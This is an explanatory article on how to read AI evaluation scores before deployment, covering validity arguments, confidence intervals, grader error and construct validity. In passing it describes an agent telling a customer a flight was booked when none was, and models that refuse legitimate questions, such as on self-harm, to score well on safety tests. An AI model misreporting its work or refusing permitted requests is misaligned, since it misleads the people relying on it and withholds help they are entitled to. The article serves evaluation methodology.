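# Interpreting AI Evaluation Results for Deployment Decisions

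## What an evaluation score is and how it reaches a decision

An AI evaluation is a structured test used to judge an AI system. AI developers evaluate their models before release and publish many of the results. Some governments run their own tests, and companies, hospitals and public agencies look at scores when they choose a model. Each faces a deployment decision: whether to release, restrict, withhold or adopt the model, and on what conditions. The evidence they see is often a single number, such as 92% on a set of medical exam questions. That number summarises the model's results on one test. Any conclusion about what the model will do elsewhere needs further assumptions, and a reader who does not know those assumptions cannot judge how well the number supports the conclusion.

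### How testers compute a score

Many evaluations are benchmarks, which have a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule so that people can compare models. Each question or task is an item. In the simplest case the tester gives the model an item, compares the answer with an answer key, repeats this for the whole set and takes the average. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of what benchmarks can show, write the result as an error:

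$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ is an item, $y_i$ is its correct answer and $n$ is the number of items. The scoring rule $\ell$ assigns a penalty to each answer, usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one in multiple-choice questions. A model that gets 920 of 1,000 questions right has an error of 0.08, or an accuracy of 92%.

AI agents, which take many steps and use tools such as a web browser, need a more elaborate test set-up. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the parts. Software called a harness gives the model instructions and tools and records each attempt. A grader, which can be code, another language model with a written rubric, or a person, then marks the attempt.

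A score depends on what the grader checks. If an agent tells a customer that it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation, a grader that checks only the conversation will count that as a success. Graders can also reject good solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking item because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, even though its solution served the customer better. The harness provides the tools, so the score measures the model and the harness together and does not cover a buyer's use of the same model in different software.

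A model's results vary between attempts, so testers must also decide how to count repeated tries. If an agent completes a task in 75% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Engineers call the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts "pass@k", and the chance of success in every attempt "pass^k". Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who needs one working solution and can throw the others away. Anthropic recommends pass^k for a customer service desk, where every caller expects the agent to work.

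### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A high number can be good or bad news, depending on what the testers measured and who is reading.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the tester tries to get its best performance. A software company that wants a coding assistant would welcome a high score on programming tasks, while a government office worried about cyberattacks would treat a high score on exploiting software flaws as a warning. Because the skills overlap, both scores may rise in the same model. Testers looking for dangerous abilities often want the model without its safeguards, and according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), developers frequently give US government testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The resulting score is evidence of the model's underlying ability, and only indirectly of what a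 member of the public could do with the released product.

Behaviour evaluations test what a model tends to do, for instance whether it deceives users, complies with harmful requests or exceeds its instructions. A score of 95% could mean that the model was honest in 95% of cases or deceptive in 95% of them, so the reader has to find out which behaviour the testers counted. Some behaviours are a problem both when a model shows them too often and when it shows them too rarely. For example, a model that refuses every request is useless, but it gets a perfect score on a test made up entirely of harmful requests. Anthropic advises teams to include both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

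Safeguards are measures that reduce harm, such as filters, refusal training and restricted access. Testers try to defeat them through "red-team testing", which NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI measurement, describes as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities. Some testers report the share of attacks that the safeguard stopped and others the share that got through, so a result of 90% could mean that most attacks failed or that most succeeded. A strong safeguard result can support releasing a model that would seem too risky based on its capability score alone, so decision-makers need to see both.

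### Who reads the score, and what they can do about it

The leaders of a company that develops models have the most options. They can release a model, hold it back, or limit who gets it. They can also train it further or add safeguards, then test it again. Several companies have committed to capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which they will require stronger protection.

US government testers have limited power over AI developers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", as the law firm McDermott explains in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers may then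 give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order creates no licensing power. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill of November 10, 2026 that would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA and generally to carry out its recommendations before deployment.

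Organisations that buy or adopt a model have a narrower concern, whether it will do a particular job in a particular place. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Many of them cannot run tests themselves. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, argue that such organisations use whatever tests are available. Those tests seldom address what the organisations care about most, such as whether a tool saves staff time or creates rework. The paper supports this with a worked example rather than a count of failed purchases, so it does not show how often the problem leads to a bad decision.

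### The argument between a score and a decision

Specialists in educational testing worked on this problem long before language models existed. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) argues that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of test scores, not to the test itself. Validating an interpretation or use means writing out every inference between the score and the claim, along with the assumptions behind it, and checking whether each is plausible. Ambitious claims need more support than modest ones. Kane adds that a sound interpretation does not by itself justify a use.

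For example, the prostate-specific antigen blood test is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. But Cook and Hatala (2016) point out in *Validation of educational assessments* that doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening. Levels are often high in men without cancer, the results lead to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not help the patient. The test is still useful for monitoring men after treatment.

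Freiesleben and Zezulka apply Kane's approach to AI benchmarks. They write it as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that a measurement $M$ together with assumptions $A$ supports an inference $I$. A large inference breaks down into smaller ones, each with its own conditions. If one of these smaller inferences fails, it can invalidate the conclusion even if the others are sound.

Suppose a model scores 92% on 1,000 medical exam questions, and a hospital is considering it for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency.

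The hospital first has to infer from the score on these questions how the model would do on similar ones. This inference assumes that the model did not learn from the test questions, that they are a random sample from some larger pool, and that there are enough of them. If so, the hospital can expect the model to score about 92% on new questions of the same kind, within a margin given by a confidence interval. The first assumption is the weakest, because exam questions circulate on the web, where developers collect training text.

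The hospital needs more evidence to say that the model is good at clinical reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka split this step into an empirical part and a conceptual one. The empirical part is whether the model does about as well on other medical tests with different formats and scoring rules. The conceptual part is whether exam questions capture what doctors mean by clinical reasoning, which is a matter of construct validity. Models' scores can change on a new test even when their ranking doesn't. When researchers used the original method to rebuild the test set of ImageNet, a well-known benchmark of labelled photographs, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. A hospital could still use such scores to choose the better of two models, but not to estimate how many patients the model will misjudge.

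To use the model for triage, the hospital must assume that it will perform nearly as well with patients as it did on the exam. Exam questions present a tidy case and a list of possible answers, whereas patients leave things out and describe their pain in their own words, and the model has to work out what to ask them. The hospital must also assume that nurses will use the output as intended. Holmes and colleagues describe a hiring tool that ranks applicants and so influences reviewers partly through the order in which they see the names. A triage tool would similarly reorder a queue of sick people, and exam results don't measure how staff would respond.

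Last, the hospital needs a decision rule, say "adopt any model that scores above 90%". Freiesleben and Zezulka take three conditions for such rules from Kane:

- The rule reflects the costs and benefits of acting on it. Accuracy treats all errors alike, but sending a heart attack to the back of the queue is far worse than seeing a sprained ankle early.
- The rule is fair across subgroups. An overall 92% is compatible with much poorer results for children.
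- The rule has no harmful side effects on the wider system compared with other rules. Nurses who lean on the tool may lose the skill to catch its mistakes.

The most important comparison is with the hospital's current triage, including its errors, and the exam score can't be used to make that comparison.

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend working through a chain like this with a four-step procedure that is standard in educational testing. The hospital might use it as follows.

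1. **Define the inference.** "The model is good at triage" is too vague to check. "With this model's advice, our nurses will sort adult patients at least as safely as they do now" can be checked.
2. **State the conditions.** The hospital writes down the assumptions at each step, including the ones about staff.
3. **Gather evidence for and against them.** Cook and Hatala advise starting with the most questionable assumption. Another thousand exam questions would strengthen only the step to similar questions. The hospital would learn more if it ran the model on past cases with known outcomes, then alongside nurses who cannot see its output, and separated the results by age and language.
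4. **Narrow the inference.** The evidence may support a second opinion for adults, with the nurse deciding, and nothing beyond that. The hospital then goes through the steps again for this smaller claim.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones may also be enough, so a failed condition weakens the argument without proving its conclusion false. They developed the framework on image classification and forecasts of people's lives, and they concede that it is harder to apply to the general abilities of language models, for which no settled theory exists. The procedure also does not set how much evidence is enough. Cook and Hatala tie that to how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be, and in triage they are serious.

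### How practitioners used benchmarks in 2024

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who work with AI about how they used benchmark scores. The interviews took place in September 2024 with eight people in research, eight in product roles and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few took a score as an absolute measure of how good a model was.

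A poor result was more likely to disqualify a model from further development or use than a good result was to qualify it. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project, while a research scientist in a product role got nervous when colleagues called a model launchable based on a benchmark. Academic researchers were the exception, because they considered a better score a success in itself. Product and policy staff wanted evidence closer to the intended use, and many built their own tests or examined outputs by hand. A PhD student who worked on medical models had found that multiple-choice results did not reflect performance in clinical settings.

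The sample is small and mostly male, and the researchers recruited partly through their own networks. They collected accounts of decisions but did not count the decisions. One software developer said he had never seen anyone launch or cancel a product because of a benchmark, which fits poorly with the main finding. The interviews also predate much of the current use of agents. NIST has since taken up the practitioners' complaint. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests.

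The caution about high scores makes sense for a buyer. A model that cannot answer exam questions is unlikely to manage triage, but answering them does not show that it can. For dangerous capabilities, the caution applies to low scores, because those are what people want to rely on when they approve a release.

Drawing conclusions from a low score also requires assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 submitted models predicted life outcomes for teenagers from about 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best result for any outcome was 0.23. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that this did not show such outcomes to be inherently unpredictable, because the models may have had too few families to learn from, or the survey may have missed relevant facts. Similarly, a model may do badly on a test of cyberattack skills because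 it had poor tools or too little time. Anyone reassured by its low score is assuming that the testers gave it what it needed to perform at its best.

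## How much a score can vary by chance

The hospital's model scored 92% on 1,000 medical exam questions. On another 1,000 questions of the same kind, it would probably have scored a little higher or lower, because some sets of questions happen to be easier than others. It might also have scored differently on a second attempt at the same questions. If a person or another model marks the answers, the marking adds random variation too. A gap between two scores, or between a score and a pass mark, is hard to interpret without knowing how large these effects are.

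### The margin around one score

Most later work on this problem builds on the approach in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items. The benchmark score then estimates the model's average score over the whole pool, and we can use ordinary sampling theory to calculate how precise the estimate is.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For items marked right or wrong, with a score $p$ on $n$ independent items, it is

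$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the pool average. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items, or 2,000.

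### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model scores 82% on a 500-item test. If the two models answered different items, or if the reader has only the two percentages, the standard errors combine as $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$. The difference is 2 points, plus or minus 4.9, so the second model could be almost 3 points worse than the first or almost 7 points better.

A reader with item-by-item results for both models on the same test can do better. Say the models got the same result on 470 items, the second model alone was right on 20, and the first alone was right on 10. The difference on each item is then 0, 1 or −1, and the standard error of the average difference is

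$$SE_{paired} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{500}\left(\frac{20+10}{500} - \left(\frac{20-10}{500}\right)^2\right)} \approx 0.011$$

That gives 2 points plus or minus 2.1. Pairing helps because a hard set of items lowers both scores and leaves the difference between them mostly unchanged. The unpaired calculation treats the two models' sampling errors as independent. In Miller's notation, pairing subtracts twice the covariance of the two models' scores from the variance of the difference, so it helps to the extent that the same items are hard for both models.

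Even so, the interval runs from −0.1 to 4.1, which just includes zero. The two models' results differ on only 30 items. If the models were equally good, each of those items would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about 10% of the time.

Most real comparisons are also noisier than this example. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the variance of the paired difference is close to $p(1-p)$, the variance for a single model. Two models near 80% on 500 items would therefore get different results on about 80 items, rather than the 30 in the example, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 points. A pair that differs on only 30 items is more likely to be two versions of the same model.

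Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how easily a table of scores can mislead. Dreadnought looks better because it leads by about 3 points on each of two benchmarks and trails by 2.5 on a third. But the third benchmark has 5,000 items, and once Miller pairs the two models' results item by item, Galleon's lead there is the only difference that chance does not easily explain.

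The same mathematics tells a tester how many items to use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \text{variance of the paired difference}}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,200 items if the models agree as often as in the example, and about 3,100 under Wang's rule of thumb. In Miller's illustration, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 items, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

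### Running the same test again

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, ten times in each of twelve set-ups. The set-ups combined three models, two harnesses and two temperatures. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of each next word.) The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. Qwen3-32B, for instance, averaged 23.9% in one harness, with single runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. Someone who ran the benchmark once before and once after a small change that did nothing could easily have reported a 3-point gain.

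Runs of an agent usually diverge within the first few percent of the text, and small early differences then lead to different solutions. Setting the temperature to zero should remove the randomness, but rounding and the way servers batch requests still change the output, and the spread of scores did not shrink. The zero setting also changed what the test measured. The score of DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. Miller advises testers not to lower the temperature to reduce noise, partly because doing so can turn run-to-run variation, which repetition removes, into variation between items, which remains however many times the test is run.

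When a tester collects one answer per item, the ordinary standard error already includes both kinds of variation. If the tester collects $K$ answers per item and averages them, it becomes

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance between items} + \frac{\text{variance between runs}}{K}\right)}$$

For Qwen3-32B, the scores from the ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, while the standard error of a 23.9% score on 500 items is 1.9 points. Squaring both figures to get variances shows that run-to-run randomness accounts for roughly half of the total variance. Averaging over more runs would remove only that half.

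Repetition often helps more in comparisons, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between items. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that solves about half of them, a gap must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. Pairing combined with averaging over many answers lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. However, the number of runs needed rises steeply for small gains. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues found that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

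If a model answers each of 500 items five times, counting the answers as 2,500 independent results makes the interval far too narrow. It is also a mistake to report only the spread between runs, as Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for doing. That spread doesn't show how much the score would vary with a different set of tasks.

A buyer can also learn from which scenarios vary, because a model with a steady overall score can still be unreliable on many of them. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one model five times, and the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet of the 32 scenarios, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs and failed them in others.

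### The items in the test and the items outside it

The margin also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that evaluators often treat as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact items in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is its performance on all the items the benchmark could have included.

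Benchmark accuracy (how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark) and generalised accuracy (how well it would do on questions like them) may both be estimated at 80%, but their uncertainty intervals differ. The benchmark's questions are fixed, so the interval for benchmark accuracy reflects only variation between runs, which takes at least two runs per question to estimate. The interval for generalised accuracy is wider because it also reflects which questions happened to be sampled. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the questions in a benchmark without differing clearly on questions like them.

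Benchmark accuracy is the right measure when only the items in the benchmark matter. Wang's example is a driving theory test with a published list of questions. A hospital that tests a model on exam questions will never see those questions again, so it needs generalised accuracy.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). They compared the simple average and its usual standard error with two alternatives. One was to run each item several times and separate the sources of variation by direct calculation. The other was a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical model that estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each item together. In its simplest form it looks like this:

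$$\log\frac{P(\text{model } m \text{ gets item } i \text{ right})}{P(\text{model } m \text{ gets item } i \text{ wrong})} = a_m - d_i$$

Here $a_m$ is the model's ability and $d_i$ is the item's difficulty, which the analyst treats as a random draw from a distribution.

NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, explains that the choice of method hardly changed the scores on GPQA-Diamond but did change the intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the usual formula gave intervals much wider than necessary because it included the luck of which items were chosen, which does not apply to that measure. For generalised accuracy, the usual formula was valid but imprecise. Running each item several times narrowed the interval, and the mixed model narrowed it further. The mixed model's improvement depends on extra assumptions about the data, some of which an analyst can check.

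The mixed model also shows where errors come from. The AI models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Their results varied more between questions on the table problems, and more between repeated attempts at the same question on the logic problems. The logic score would therefore gain more precision from rerunning the test, and the table score from adding new questions. The mixed model's difficulty estimates can also help find faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates bore little relation to the difficulty labels the question writers assigned.

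### Items that come in groups

All the margins so far assume that items are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or include many versions of one problem. A model that misreads a passage may get all the questions on it wrong, so ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten about different passages.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

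$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

In this formula, $m$ is the number of items per group, and $\rho$ (rho) measures how similar the results within a group are. When $\rho$ is 0, the items are effectively independent. When it is 1, every item in a group gives the same result, so the group provides only as much information as one item.

If the 500 items in the first example are ten questions on each of 50 passages, and $\rho$ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The margin is multiplied by the square root of 3.7, which widens it from 3.5 points to 6.7. The test is about as precise as one with 135 independent items.

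Miller calculated the effect on real results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions per passage, and MGSM has the same maths problems in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Standard error, ignoring groups | Standard error, with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

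DROP has nearly three times as many items as RACE-H but gives a less precise score.

How much grouped questions add to the chance variation in a score depends heavily on the kind of group. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small maths model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school maths problem from a template. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from ten templates. With ten templates, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so about half the time. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, where tasks are grouped by the software project they come from, the correlation was typically about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from just two projects gave only as precise a score as about 26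 tasks chosen at random.

Correcting the interval after the test works badly with very few groups, because the data then contain almost no information about how groups differ. Qiu addresses this by estimating $\rho$ from earlier results on the same benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, ten earlier submissions were enough to predict the increase in spread for a typical new system to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. The textbook formula was less accurate because it ignores details such as how many templates or projects are available to draw from.

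### Tests with few items

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many tests of advanced abilities are too small for this to hold. Expert-written items are expensive, and many benchmarks have only tens of items, including a set of competition maths problems with 15.

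If a model gets 19 of 20 items right, the usual formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%. At 20 out of 20 it gives an interval of zero width, as if no doubt remained. (The mirror image, a safety test with no observed failures, needs its own treatment.)

Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores. With 100 items, the usual "95%" interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend two replacements for a single score on independent items. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, is

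$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \quad z = 1.96$$

For 19 successes in 20 items, the interval runs from 76% to 99%. The other replacement is a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every true score from 0% to 100% is equally likely and updates it with the results. After $S$ successes in $n$ items, the updated distribution of the true score is a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + S$ and $1 + n - S$, and the interval is its middle 95%. In this example it is also 76% to 99%.

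For grouped items or paired comparisons on small tests, the paper recommends Bayesian methods that model the groups or the pairing explicitly. The simulations favour these methods somewhat, because the researchers drew the true scores from the same distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumed. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

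Coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% at 100 items is a modest shortfall, and the choice of formula makes almost no difference in larger tests. For a score of 80% on 500 items, the Wilson interval is 76.3% to 83.3%, and the simple formula gives 76.5% to 83.5%. Ignoring groups of related items is usually a much bigger mistake. But the better formulas take no extra effort to use, and decision-makers should be suspicious of any small test whose interval extends past 100% or has no width.

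### Graders that make mistakes

Many tests have no answer key, so a language model grades the answers. Its marks vary a little if it grades the same answers again. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ran one grader ten times on the same answers. The variation was small enough that the scores still separated strong models from weak ones, but it was about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

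A consistent grader can still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that models marking essays were highly self-consistent, but each erred in its own direction. Averaging repeated marks from such a grader reduces random variation but does not remove the grader's bias.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the errors distort a result. Let $q_1$ be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and $q_0$ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the true score is $\theta$, the expected reported score is

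$$(q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

A grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones reports a true score of 50% as 60% and a true score of 90% as 84%. It shrinks a real gap of 10 points between two models to 6. Testers can work back to the true score if they know the grader's error rates. They can estimate those rates by having people mark a sample of the same answers, but the interval must then include the uncertainty in the estimates. With this grader and a reported score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that it takes about 200 human-marked answers to get an interval less than 10 points wide, however many answers the grader marks.

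The choice of grader can affect a score more than anything else in the test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models grade 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements over particular responses added another 16.7%. Across Messing's safety and political-ideology tests, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected margins would be two to three times as wide. Adding more items does not reduce this error, because the same grader scores every item. Using three graders and three versions of the grading prompt roughly halved the standard error. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study used only three graders and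 36 underlying prompts, and the corrected margin is too wide for someone who cares only about the verdicts of one fixed panel. Still, anyone relying on a safety score from a single AI grader needs evidence that another competent grader would have given a similar one.

### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval covers only the kinds of variation included in its calculation. If exam questions are a poor test of clinical reasoning, using a million of them will narrow the interval but won't make the score a better measure of clinical reasoning. If testers gave a model poor tools or too little time, the interval applies to its score under those conditions, not to the score it could have reached with better ones. The usual interval also doesn't account for a developer trying many variants and publishing the best.

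Changes of setting are a common problem for agents because a buyer's software often differs from the tester's. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks on a scale where 1 means a ranking would fully hold up under new conditions of the kind studied. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model in a particular harness, scored from 0.94 to 0.99 for new tasks. Rankings of the models themselves, which are meant to hold in other harnesses too, scored from 0.15 to 0.84. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the model scores by at most about 0.10, because the benchmarks had tried too few harnesses. A company that plans to use the tested harness can therefore rely on the ranking much more than one that plans to build its own.

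Published scores vary by more than their error bars suggest. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 reported results. When several organisations had published the same measure for the same model, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Readers can rarely make this comparison, because only one organisation had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

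### Clear differences and differences that matter

A statistically clear difference can be too small to matter. On a test with 50,000 independent items, a lead of half a point would be clear, because the margin under Wang's rule of thumb is about 0.35 points. If a company needs a gain of at least 3 points to justify retraining its staff on a new model, it should ignore that lead.

A difference that is not statistically significant can still be large. The unpaired comparison of 80% and 82% had an interval from about −3 to 7 points. Reporting it as "no significant difference" would suggest that the two models are equally good, but the data are compatible with a gap that would change the company's decision. The paired interval, from −0.1 to 4.1 points, is also inconclusive because it contains both 0 and 3. The company needs either to collect more items or runs or to decide under uncertainty.

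How much certainty the company needs depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If the two models cost the same and switching is easy, the company can choose the one that scored 82%. A simple Bayesian calculation from the 20-to-10 split, with no initial preference for either model, gives about a 96% chance that this model is better on such items. The 95% standard for confidence intervals is a convention that deployment decisions don't have to follow.

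When comparing a score with a pass mark, check the end of the interval where a mistake would do harm. The hospital's model scored 92% on 1,000 independent questions, with a margin of 1.7 points, so the whole interval is just above the 90% it requires. If the exam has several questions about each case and the design effect is 2, the margin grows to 2.4 points and the lower end falls to 89.6%. The hospital could then no longer claim with the same confidence that the model meets its standard. For a dangerous capability, the upper end matters, because a model that scored just under a limit may actually be above it.

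## Whether a test measures what its name says

A test can have a small margin of error and still measure the wrong thing. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives an example from biosecurity. Testers add errors to published laboratory protocols and see whether a model can find them. A model that finds most of them may also be able to help someone whose experiment has failed, but the test is not direct evidence of that. The person may have followed a correct protocol badly, and the model would have to work that out from their description. The format of a question also affects what it measures. Many people who couldn't name the capital of Laos from memory could pick Vientiane from a list that also included London, Paris and Rome.

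Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality in its name. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Nobody can observe an AI model's "reasoning" or "harmlessness" directly either, so designers have to pick tasks that stand in for the quality. Those tasks may leave out part of it or reward something else, such as skill at multiple-choice tests.

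Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, said that tests of whether AI could help people make biological weapons arguably miss important physical obstacles to making one, and that they are not strong evidence that a model would enable an amateur to do it. Answering this objection would probably require studies of people doing physical laboratory work with and without AI. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible. A score can therefore justify a precaution even if it is too weak to support the claim in the test's name.

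### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how carefully researchers build their tests. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences, up to 2024, for papers about benchmarks and language models, and found 2,189 candidates. A language model screened out most as off topic. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each one, a reviewer recorded what quality the benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks and scoring rule it used, and what its designers concluded.

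About 78% of the papers defined the quality they tested. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a definition that experts broadly accept. Just over half of the papers (53%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

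Reusing convenient material can distort a test in ways that are easy to overlook. Some maths benchmarks take their questions from AIME, a school competition that does not allow calculators. AIME's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on these questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark designers:

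1. Define the quality precisely, state what the test leaves out, and measure separate parts separately.
2. Keep other skills out of the score. A model that knows the answer but gets the required output format wrong should not look ignorant.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks.
4. If items come from an older test, report this and compare results on the two.
5. Check whether models saw the items in training, and keep some items private.
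6. Report uncertainty, and justify the number of items.
7. Study the errors to find out whether they come from a lack of the quality or from something else.
8. Explain why these tasks and this scoring rule support the conclusion.

Bean and colleagues try the list on GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. Its designers described the problems clearly, wrote them from scratch and reported several runs. They also gave their model a calculator, so that arithmetic slips would not count as failures of reasoning. But the designers did not analyse errors, and models later did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals were in their training data. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

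The review's percentages are approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer, and where two reviewers rated the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out tests that companies publish without going through a conference, which feature heavily in release decisions.

### Refusal rates and the two ways to fail

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) says that when a developer calls a model safer than the last one, it means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built". According to the post, a safety evaluation measures whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be.

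Many safety tests actually measure how often the model refuses. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's main example. A model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm could score well, even though it would turn away people in crisis who need support or directions to human help.

In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same subjects, Model A refuses all the harmful requests and 40 of the harmless ones. Model B refuses 97 of the harmful requests and 3 of the harmless ones. A test with only the harmful requests would rank Model A higher, 100% to 97%, and would not count its 40 refusals of legitimate questions. The post therefore repeats Anthropic's earlier advice to test for both harmful compliance and needless refusal. Decision-makers should ask for the two rates separately, because any average of them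 depends on the mix of requests in the test.

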